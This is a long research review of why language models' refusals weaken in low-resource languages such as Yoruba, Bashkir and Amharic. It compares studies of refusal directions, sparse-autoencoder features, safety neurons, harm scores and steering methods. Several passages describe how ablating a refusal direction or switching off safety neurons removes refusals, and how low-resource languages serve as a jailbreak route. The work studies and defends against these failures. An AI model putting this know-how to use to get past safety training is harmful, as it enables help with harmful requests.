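Suppose the extracted direction is the sum of the true direction $r$ and an error $e$ at right angles to it. Its cosine with the true direction is:

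$$\cos\theta=\frac{|r|}{\sqrt{|r|^2+|e|^2}}$$

The cosine is 0.97 if the signal is four times as strong as the error, 0.71 if they are equally strong, and 0.24 if the signal is a quarter as strong. A language with a weak harm signal could therefore use the same mechanism as English and still yield a direction that looks almost unrelated to the English one. The error needn't be random, because differences in topic and phrasing could dominate the average when the harm signal is weak.

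In Ivanova's study, the Bashkir refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, the layer she used, with a cosine of about −0.01. Bashkir aligned best with English later, around layers 35–40, and Tajik earlier, around layers 20–25. She suggests that the model encodes the refusal signal for these languages at different depths. This is possible, but a search over many layers and token positions will always find a best match somewhere. Confirming her suggestion would require intervening at those layers and showing that refusal changes.

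Removing the English direction eliminated about four fifths of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir, while removing the Bashkir direction eliminated none overall. The opposite result would have been good evidence for a separate Bashkir mechanism. Instead, these refusals seem to depend mostly on the mechanism that the English direction controls.

The same reasoning applies to Yoruba. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen but better in Gemma, the model that refused Yoruba requests most often. One would expect this if a direction's quality depends on how many refusals there are to extract it from. Aziz and colleagues, who extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, avoid the problem by using a direction from high-resource languages.

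### Features shared between languages

A direction can hide differences because it averages over many prompts and combines everything that separates harmful from harmless ones. Researchers can look more closely with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's vector from a small selection of features:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i s_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each $s_i$ is that feature's strength on a given prompt, and $b$ is a constant. There are thousands of features, but most have a strength of zero on any one prompt.

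A feature's meaning might shift between languages. A feature that predicts refusal in English could be unrelated to refusal in Japanese or even predict compliance. Researchers can check for this by measuring, separately in each language, whether the feature is stronger when the model refuses. But this test can easily exaggerate the shift. If researchers pick the features that best predict refusal in English, some will have been picked by luck and will do worse in any other language. A judge that is given only the first 30 tokens of a Japanese reply may also miss a refusal that follows a polite opening and count the reply as compliance. And because the test measures only correlation, it can't show that the feature causes refusal in either language.

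A larger analysis, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), reduces some of these problems. It covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Upadhyaya and Sikdar asked the models about risky or unethical uses of technology and had other language models judge whether the replies were harmful. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best predicted a harmless one. A feature therefore counts as shared only if it predicts the same outcome in both languages being compared.

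They measured overlap by dividing the number of features two languages share by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. If the languages have five features each and share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. They also compared the directions of the features, because two languages may use different features that have nearly the same effect on the residual stream.

Languages shared almost no features in the early layers. In Llama and Gemma, overlap was greatest in the middle layers. In Gemma's middle layers, for example, German and Chinese had an overlap of 0.43 for harmless replies. In both models, though, the features that best predicted the outcome were mostly in the late layers. In Qwen, overlap kept increasing and reached 0.60 for Indonesian and Vietnamese in the late layers.

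English overlapped the least with the other languages in the late layers of all three models. Its highest overlap with any of them was 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. If other languages reached refusal through English, one would expect English to overlap with them the most. Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore question whether the transfer of safety from English has a basis in the model's internal geometry.

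The finding rests on five features per layer, which may be too few to represent a mechanism that involves hundreds. If models seldom gave harmful replies in English, there would also be few examples for identifying the features that predict them, the reverse of the selection problem in Bashkir. The measure also misses a hub in the middle layers if English and the other languages diverge again before the output. None of the eight languages is among the least resourced, so the results don't show what happens in languages such as Yoruba.

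Interventions showed that safety features can be tied to a particular language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the features that predicted harmless replies in Vietnamese and replaced those that predicted harmful ones with their Chinese counterparts. This reduced harmful replies by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama kept writing in Vietnamese, but the share of Qwen's lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The refusal direction may be similar across languages even if some of the features that contribute to it also affect which language the model writes in.

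### Safety neurons

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons that languages share. They define a neuron as a single row or column in the weight matrices of the model's attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. To find the neurons that matter for safety, they switched neurons off and measured how much the output changed. For each language, they took the 3% with the largest effect on harmful prompts and discarded those that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. They counted a language's safety neurons as shared if they were also in the English set.

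The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils) rose when the team switched off each group. AdvBench-x and MultiJail are multilingual sets of harmful prompts.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety neurons for the language | 25.9 | 32.6 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
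| Only those shared with English | 9.5 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Switching off random neurons changed the rate by less than 3 points, so both groups affect refusal. The effect of the shared neurons was only about a sixth to a third as large as that of the full sets, though Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable and conclude that other languages depend on an English-aligned "backbone". The comparison isn't exact, because the first row averages over all the languages tested and the second leaves out English. The shared sets are also smaller, so each neuron in them may matter more. Even so, neurons that English doesn't share could account for much of the full sets' effect.

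Defining the shared set through English also guarantees that English looks central. The team never tested whether neurons shared between, say, Thai and Korean but absent from the English set would have the same effect. A shared set defined through Chinese might have made Chinese look just as central.

A related experiment on models that handle both images and text gives better evidence that the shared neurons are the important ones. *One Anchor for All* (2026) found that switching off safety neurons shared across languages raised the attack success rate substantially in all ten languages, while switching off those specific to one language raised it only slightly. *Safety Kernel* (2026) likewise found a small set of neurons whose suppression weakened refusal in several languages. Setting these neurons to their state during a refusal reduced unsafe replies in other languages.

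Languages seem to share more of their refusal mechanism when they are closely related. In a Qwen vision-language model, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found that French, Spanish and German had about 55–60% of their safety neurons in common, while Chinese shared about 30–40% with Indo-European languages. This looks more like overlapping mechanisms than a single one that every language uses in full. A low-resource language such as Belarusian may therefore benefit from its closeness to a well-resourced one such as Russian.

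Training results also point to a shared mechanism. Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prompts and refusals in several languages, leaving out one language at a time. When they left out Bengali, the attack success rate in Bengali still fell from 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the test set, so refusals learned in other languages carried over to it. The choice of neurons was only part of the reason. In a separate comparison without a held-out language, training randomly chosen neurons also reduced attack success considerably, though by less.

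### Registering harm and refusing in Sarvam-30B

The evidence so far suggests that languages share the middle of the refusal process more than the end. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines both stages in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the main Indian languages. It uses 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

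A simple classifier trained to identify a prompt's language from the model's internal vectors was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Guessing would give 17%. Layer 11 is therefore relatively language-neutral, and the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts almost coincide across languages there. The directions for the Indian languages matched each other, with a cosine of about 0.95, even more closely than they matched the English one. English still had an advantage, because its harmful and harmless averages were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as far apart as those of the other languages.

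Adding this shared harm direction at layer 10 for every token the model generated turned 65% of the harmful replies in Indian languages into refusals. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless prompts, and a random direction of the same size changed only about 13% of the harmful replies. Adding the direction only once, while the model processed the prompt, had an effect that faded within about two layers, so refusal in this model seems to build up as it writes.

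The later stage was less uniform. Sarvam is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers identified the ten experts in each layer whose use was most strongly associated with harmful prompts. Each Indian language shared five to seven of these with English at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, which is roughly what chance would produce. The experts associated with particular types of harm still overlapped at about three times the chance level, so the late layers weren't entirely language-specific.

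The researchers suggest that this divergence may explain why a model can detect harm in every language but refuse more often in some than in others. Their evidence is only correlational, though, and they didn't replace the late experts for one language with those for another to see whether refusals returned. They found the same loss of overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English.

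English has some influence even in this multilingual model. When it answers Indian-language prompts, 90–95% of the characters in its written reasoning are Latin letters or other basic characters, and the logit lens shows words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9. These words may appear only because the model is preparing to reason in English. The results may also partly reflect Sarvam's training, which emphasised the five Indian languages far more than most models' training does. They don't show whether harm is as well represented in Tajik or Yoruba.

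### An English mechanism or a shared one

On balance, the experiments favour a shared mechanism. Refusal directions from Thai or Belarusian remove refusal in many languages about as well as English ones do, and English has less in common with other languages in the late layers than it should if it were a hub. No experiment shows a feature that represents the English form of a harmful request and triggers refusal only after the model has converted a request in another language into that form. The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest for languages in which models already refuse reliably. For Bashkir and Tajik, it consists mainly of the effects of the English direction in one model.

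The third link should therefore be that refusal depends on a representation that languages share and that English prompts activate most strongly. Under this version, a weak harm signal could still cause the jailbreak.

It also allows the process to fail later, after the model has registered the harm. A Tajik prompt might produce an adequate signal in the middle layers, but the later, more language-specific layers might not turn it into a refusal. Ivanova's partial success in restoring refusals is compatible with either failure, since strengthening the signal might have made up for its weakness or for a poor connection to the layers that produce the refusal.

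## Whether the harm signal is missing or too weak

The fourth link in the explanation is that a harmful prompt in a low-resource language produces too weak a harm signal, so the model complies. Two papers from 2026 measured this signal and reached different conclusions. Aziz and colleagues found that models still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages, although the harm scores are lower. Oppong and colleagues found that in most cases less than 10% of the English refusal signal remains.

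If the harm signal is missing, the model has to learn to recognise harm in Yoruba. If it is only weak, strengthening it should restore refusals. If the failure occurs in later layers instead, strengthening the signal might not help much.

### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested three models on an extended version of PolyRefuse with ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. These are the percentages of harmful prompts that the models refused:

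| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 |
| Low-resource average | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 72.7 | 9.8 |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused only about 10% of harmless low-resource prompts, so they were usually still distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent. Qwen was an exception in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals there had little to do with harm.

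Not all the remaining replies were harmful answers, because the judge was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. The judge also tended to overcount refusals. Human annotators agreed with it on 92.5% of 600 low-resource replies, and in most of the disagreements it had labelled a reply a refusal when the annotators hadn't.

To measure the harm signal, the team computed a direction from prompts in all ten high-resource languages instead of English alone. Removing this direction at the most effective layer cut refusals in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so refusal depends on it. They then calculated the harm score of each prompt and measured how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their measure was the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a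 higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{harmful}}>s_{\text{harmless}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest was far above 0.5. Some languages with a high AUC had very low refusal rates.

However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average and were less likely to reach the range in which models refuse. AUC doesn't measure this drop, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a language fell by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same even if the model stopped refusing altogether.

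The paper's title calls these failures "action failures, not representation failures", which is a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports, because a lower harm score could reasonably count as a weaker representation of harm. The text makes a more defensible claim, that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures.

### How much of the English signal remains

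Oppong and colleagues translated a set of questions that models should refuse into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second, localised version of each prompt, which kept the harmful intent but sounded more natural. The team then examined layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

For each language, they computed a vector $r_{\text{lang}}$ in the same way as a refusal direction. They compared it with the English direction, $r_{\text{en}}$, using a quantity they call the *retained component*:

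$$\text{retained}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{lang}}}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times 100$$

This is the gap between the average harm scores of harmful and harmless prompts in that language, as a percentage of the gap in English. At 100% the gaps are equal, and at 0% harmful and harmless prompts have the same average score. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones. These are the values for the literal translations, in percent:

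| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. Localising the prompts changed the values by about 3 percentage points at most, so culturally specific wording can't account for much of the loss.

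The retained component can be low because $r_{\text{lang}}$ is short or because it points in a different direction from $r_{\text{en}}$. Direction matters more here. The paper's cosines imply that $r_{\text{lang}}$ was between 28% and 60% as long as $r_{\text{en}}$, but the two were close to perpendicular in every case except Swahili in Llama. If the harm signal were only weaker, it would still be parallel to the English one. Either these models represent harm differently in low-resource languages, or most of the difference between the two sets of prompts is unrelated to harm.

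The retained component describes only the models' internal geometry. To measure refusals, the team calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with one of a fixed list of refusals, because they considered automatic judges unreliable in these languages. The probability averaged about 1%, but this method probably misses most refusals. For Swahili the average was about 0.2%, whereas Aziz and colleagues, using different prompts, found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen 22.9%. The refusal probability also doesn't track the retained component. Hausa had the highest probability, at 3.6%, but its retained component was close to zero in all three models.

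Oppong and colleagues also argue that the models often understand a request but fail to connect it to refusal. Their clearest example is a Swahili exchange in which Mistral agrees to help with a request about stolen goods. They write in the main text that the model clearly understood the request, but in the note accompanying the example they write that it failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one. They describe their evidence as correlational and recommend activation patching as a next step.

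### How both results could be true

An example with invented numbers shows when the two findings are compatible. Suppose harmful English prompts average 10 on a harm score and harmless ones average 0, with scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the model refuses any prompt that scores above 6, it will refuse nearly all harmful English prompts and almost no harmless ones.

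In a low-resource language, suppose harmless prompts still average 0 but harmful ones average less than 10. When both groups have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUC is:

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of a group, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The results for different averages are:

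| Average score of harmful prompts | Retained component | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | nearly 1 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.98 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.71 | almost none |
| −0.7 | −7% | 0.31 | almost none |

When harmful prompts have an average harm score of 3, both papers could be right. The model has lost 70% of the English signal and refuses almost nothing, but the scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Swahili in Llama, which retains 27.3% of the signal, might be an example.

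The results are harder to reconcile at 8% retained, because the AUC falls to 0.71. The scores might vary less within a language than the example assumes. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the AUC would be 0.87, which is in the range that Aziz and colleagues report. But if the retained component is negative, the AUC will be below 0.5 for any standard deviation that is the same for both groups.

Both teams tested Amharic and Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the four combinations had a negative retained component, yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above 0.5 in every low-resource language. The two sets of results are easy to reconcile only for Swahili in Llama.

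The choice of measure may also explain why some researchers describe harm as poorly separated outside English. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared how seven models represent toxic and non-toxic text, mainly in English, Hindi, Chinese and German. One of their measures was the *Bhattacharyya distance*, which is larger when two groups overlap less. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, it is:

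$$D=\frac{(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}})^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

In the invented example, this distance falls from 12.5 in English to 1.1 when harmful prompts average 3, while the AUC falls only from nearly 1 to 0.98. Researchers could therefore conclude from the same data either that the groups are much less separated than in English or that they are still easy to tell apart.

Verma and Bharadwaj found large differences between languages and concluded that alignment needs language-specific training. Their results have limited relevance to the jailbreak, because none of their four main languages is among the least resourced and they used toxic sentences rather than requests for harmful help. They also measured the last layer, where representations are more specific to each language than in the middle layers.

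### Why the teams disagree on Amharic and Swahili

The most likely reason is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca and differ from the harmful ones in topic and style as well as in harm. Translation preserves these differences, which makes the two groups easier to separate and the languages look more alike.

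Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from unrelated datasets: a prompt-safety dataset for English, an English–Twi parallel corpus for Twi, and collections of instructions for the other three languages. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore includes differences between datasets, which vary by language.

Suppose harm adds (3, 0) to a vector in both English and Swahili, and the mismatch between datasets adds (2, 0) in English and (−4, 1) in Swahili. The measured differences are then (5, 0) and (−1, 1), so the retained component is −20%, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

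The first design probably overstates how much of the harm signal languages share, and the second probably understates it. A better design would pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and translate both. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* did this with Sarvam-30B, and its cosines and distances imply a retained component of roughly 53–60% for the Indian languages. But Sarvam's training emphasised those languages, so the figure for Amharic in an ordinary model could be much lower.

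The choice of layer may matter in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16, but it can't explain much in Qwen, where the layers were 15 and 16. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that the layers most informative about whether a reply would be harmful differed between models, so using the same layer number in every model is risky.

The two teams also used different reference directions. A direction averaged over ten languages should contain less that is specific to English prompts. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the averaged direction reduced refusal more than removing the English one did, so the choice of direction may explain part of the teams' disagreement about Qwen. In Llama, removing either direction had a similar effect.

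Oppong and colleagues have other evidence that the retained component misses part of the harm signal. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts from English vectors and applied it to the other languages. It classified harmful Swahili prompts in Mistral as unsafe with fairly high confidence, although the retained component for those prompts was negative. If its confidence was lower for harmless Swahili prompts, this supports the idea that harm information remains outside the English refusal direction.

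The high AUCs may also partly reflect topic rather than harmfulness. A score that responded to any mention of weapons or hacking would separate most of the harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions, even if it couldn't detect whether a request was harmful. Aziz and colleagues partly address this by testing their classifiers on two other sets of harmful prompts, MultiJail and IndoSafety. Native speakers translated the MultiJail prompts. For IndoSafety, native speakers wrote or edited prompts in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, some of them about specifically Indonesian harms.

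The best classifiers for Gemma had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 93.3% on MultiJail and 90.2% on IndoSafety. For Llama, the best results were 76.5% and 71.3%. The scores therefore don't depend entirely on the wording of the original test sets or on quirks of Google Translate.

But the harmless prompts were still translations of Alpaca, so the classifiers could have used topic to help tell them from the harmful ones. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, where the wording is often less obviously dangerous, as one would expect if the score partly reflects topic. The models themselves refused only 6–16% of the harmful IndoSafety prompts, even though the set includes standard Indonesian, a language with plenty of online text, so the kind of harm may matter as much as the language.

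### Registering harm and deciding to refuse

The meaning of a harm score can also depend on the token at which researchers measure it. Chat templates add several marker tokens between the request and the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors at the last token of the request with those at the last marker token in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

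At the last token of the request, the vectors clustered by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that a model went on to answer were mostly still in the harmful cluster. At the last marker, the vectors clustered by whether the model would refuse, so the harmful requests it answered were among the harmless ones. Removing the markers cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse happens at the markers.

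Zhao and colleagues confirmed the distinction by intervening. They followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer was no. Adding the direction found at the last token of the request tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the one found at the last marker still tended to produce "No", which might also be the start of a refusal. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact.

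Aziz et al. and Oppong et al. both took their measurements at the final token. If this was the template's last marker, their scores may mostly reflect the decision to refuse. A low score in Yoruba would then be another sign that the model isn't going to refuse, rather than the reason it doesn't. An AUC of 0.85 would mean that harmful prompts usually come closer to triggering a refusal than harmless ones, but it wouldn't show how strongly the model registers harm.

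Measuring low-resource prompts at both tokens could test this. If the harm signal at the end of a Yoruba request is as strong as in English and only the refusal signal is weak, the fourth link is wrong, because the model detected the harm but did not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found this combination in harmful English requests that models answered, but neither of the other two teams compared the tokens.

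### Restoring refusals by strengthening the signal

Aziz and colleagues added their pooled direction to Qwen's vectors in increasing amounts. As the threshold explanation predicts, refusals of harmful prompts rose in every group of languages, but low-resource languages needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rate.

Adding the same amount to every score can block harmful prompts without blocking many harmless ones only if the scores separate the two groups well. In the invented example where harmful prompts average 3, adding 4.5 makes the model refuse 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones. If harmful prompts average only 0.8, adding 5.6 makes it refuse 66% of harmful prompts and 34% of harmless ones. Adding more would raise both refusal rates.

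The team therefore trained a classifier to decide which prompts to strengthen. It uses ten directions from high-resource languages and 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If it labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the pooled direction, and otherwise the system removes it. They measured success as *selectivity*, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused:

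| Method | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| New classifier | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 52.8 | 6.8 |

The team adapted two existing steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, to use the same data. Neither improved on the unmodified models, so those models are the better baseline for the new method, which gains about 20 points over them.

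Without examples from the target language, the new classifier improved selectivity in Qwen and Gemma but lowered it in Llama, from 26.6 to 19.0 points. Llama's harm scores in low-resource languages are evidently not just its high-resource scores scaled down.

The classifier's success shows that the vectors contain enough information to tell many harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not that the model's own refusal mechanism can use this information. The results after the system added the direction are more informative on this point. Gemma refused 99% of the harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen and 61% for Llama.

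The weak-signal explanation fits Gemma very well, but it fits Amharic in Qwen badly. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts correctly, but Qwen still failed to refuse 62% of those after the system had strengthened the signal. Strengthening it further might have worked, or later layers may be failing to turn the signal into a refusal. Some of the replies may also have been too garbled for the judge to recognise as refusals. Ivanova had similarly mixed results when she added the English direction in Bashkir and Tajik.

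Aziz and colleagues report that their method preserved the models' general abilities, but their test could hardly have detected any damage. Before the intervention, the models scored between 23% and 35% in the low-resource languages on a multilingual version of MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

### Imposing the English direction on African languages

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, used only English prompts to find a refusal direction, then imposed it on prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The method raises any harm score below a chosen minimum $\alpha$ to that minimum:

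$$h\leftarrow h+\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot v)\,v$$

Vectors that already score above $\alpha$ stay the same. The test used about 100 harmful prompts in each language and 50 harmless ones for comparison.

Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in all four languages. Llama-3-8B's rose by about 80 points, but the model also refused nearly every harmless prompt. Mistral-7B gave the best balance. Its refusal rate on harmful Igala prompts rose by 75 points, and it refused only 6% of harmless prompts.

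The method gives harmful and harmless prompts the same score if both start below the minimum. If refusal depended only on that score, Mistral should have refused both equally often, as Llama-3-8B nearly did. Mistral must have been using some other information to tell them apart. That would be good evidence that the model detects harm in Igala and can use that information once the refusal signal is strong enough.

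But a manual check of 128 replies weakens that conclusion. In most of the apparent refusals from the 7B and 8B models, the model was only saying that it was unsure about the language. In the 70B model, 92% of the flagged replies in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were real refusals. However, Faruna didn't measure how often the 70B model refused harmless prompts, so no model has both a majority of real refusals and a check that it still answers harmless requests.

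Faruna also tried a single sparse-autoencoder feature in place of the full direction in Llama-3-8B. The feature changed the model's output on harmless prompts less than the full direction did. It raised refusals by 53 to 70 points in Hausa, Igala and Igbo, but by only 6 points in Yoruba. It isn't clear why the feature had so little effect in Yoruba, where the full direction had raised refusals by 81 points.

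There is also reason to be cautious about some of the figures. The paper reports that the method failed in Arabic on every model, but one of its tables shows a gain of 21 points for Llama-3-8B. That model already refused 90% of harmful Arabic prompts, so the gain would bring its refusal rate to 111%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives starting refusal rates of 11% in Arabic and 1% in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues found 82.5% and 43.5%. The two studies used different prompts, decoding settings and ways of identifying refusals, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

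### Whether closeness to English predicts refusal

A harm signal can be weak without the prompt having an English-like representation. But the English-centred explanation also predicts that a model is more likely to refuse a harmful prompt the more closely its representation of that prompt resembles its representation of the English version.

A direct test would measure this resemblance for many harmful Yoruba prompts and check whether it predicts refusal, controlling for how well the model understood each prompt. Another would copy middle-layer vectors from the English version of a prompt into the Yoruba run and check whether this restored refusal. No published study seems to have done either in a low-resource language.

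The closest measurement of distance from English comes from Faruna. It compares the average vector for harmful English prompts with the average for harmful prompts in another language, and defines *drift* as 1 minus their cosine. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Language | Drift from English | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.41 | 30 |
| Igala | 0.55 | 16 |
| Hausa | 0.60 | 22 |
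| Arabic | 0.90 | 90 |
| Swahili | 0.95 | 46 |
| Yoruba | 0.95 | 14 |

The English-centred explanation predicts that refusals fall as drift increases. Here the correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.4, mostly because of Arabic. Six languages are too few to establish a trend, and drift compares whole vectors, including the parts that reflect script or language identity. But these figures do not support the idea that a language's overall distance from English determines how often the model refuses.

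The separation between harmful and harmless prompts seems to be a better predictor of attack success. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) found that harmful prompts were less separated from harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that this shortfall correlated strongly with attack success. Training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the shortfall as a signal reduced attack success in low-resource languages to near zero. This supports the fourth link, but the training may have changed more than the separation, and the measure doesn't show whether the model processes prompts in an English-like form.

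Aziz and colleagues also found that the harmful prompts their method failed to correct lay closer to the classifier's decision boundary than those it corrected. This fits the idea that many failures are borderline cases. But the boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts, so a prompt's distance from it doesn't measure how English-like its representation is.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found in *Tongue-Tied* that English tokens had a higher logit-lens probability in the later layers of fine-tuned models during safe replies than during unsafe ones. They measured this while the models were generating their replies, so it may only mean that the models tended to word their refusals in English.

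A patching experiment would have to avoid a similar problem, because the vector at the end of an English prompt may already contain the decision to refuse, as well as a tendency to write in English. If copying it into a Yoruba run produced a refusal, researchers might only have transferred that decision. They would need to patch the vectors at the request's tokens, in layers before the decision forms, and confirm that vectors from harmless English prompts don't also cause refusals.

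Researchers should also try vectors from German or Thai versions of the request, because the English-like form itself matters only if the English vectors work better.

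## Sparse safety training data as an explanation

A simpler explanation of the jailbreak is that developers show a model many refusals in English and few or none in Yoruba, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests in English but still answers them in Yoruba. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the model's middle layers represent a Yoruba request in an English-like, language-neutral or Yoruba-specific form.

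*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English. The gap in harmful replies between high- and low-resource languages also seems to open during safety training. In *The Language Barrier*, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies almost equally often in both groups before safety training, but Meta's safety-trained chat version gave them far more often in low-resource languages. The English-centred explanation predicts the same pattern, though, because a weak harm signal in low-resource languages makes no difference until safety training ties refusal to that signal.

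Languages with plenty of text but little safety training are more informative. Meta lists Thai but not Japanese among the eight languages that Llama 3.1 supports. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests far more often in Japanese than in Thai, while in Qwen and Gemma the two languages were only about a point apart. One would expect this result if Thai refusals in Llama's training data caused the gap.

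Polish is a counterexample. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.25% of harmful Polish requests, a lower rate than in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. Meta supports those three languages but not Polish. It doesn't support Latvian either, and the rate there was 34.55%. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Meta's list of supported languages doesn't show how many refusals the model was trained on in each language.

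### Where the predictions differ

Both explanations predict that a model trained mostly on English refusals will answer more harmful requests in Yoruba. They differ over what should happen when researchers change the training:

| Change | If sparse safety data is the cause | If English-centred processing is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add refusals in Yoruba | Refusals rise, even if harm scores stay low | Refusals rise mainly if harm scores rise |
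| Add refusals in English only | Little change in Yoruba | Refusals rise most in languages well aligned with English |
| Align Yoruba prompts with English ones, without adding refusals | Little change | Refusals rise |
| Add ordinary Yoruba text to pretraining | No more refusals, and perhaps more usable harmful answers | Refusals rise as Yoruba prompts reach the shared space |

The middle column describes a strict version of the explanation, in which a model needs training examples of refusals in each language. In a looser version, refusals carry over to similar languages. This version needs a definition of similarity, and the obvious one is that two languages are similar if the model represents them similarly. The looser version is then hard to tell apart from the explanation based on a shared concept space.

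### Adding refusals in more languages

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* reports an early experiment that fine-tuned ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) on very little data. ChatGPT expanded some English seed examples into 50 requests with suitable replies, then translated them into nine other languages, making 500 pairs in total. Only 15 of the original 50 requests were unsafe. Fine-tuning on all 500 pairs reduced ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies in the nine languages from 10.19% to 3.95%.

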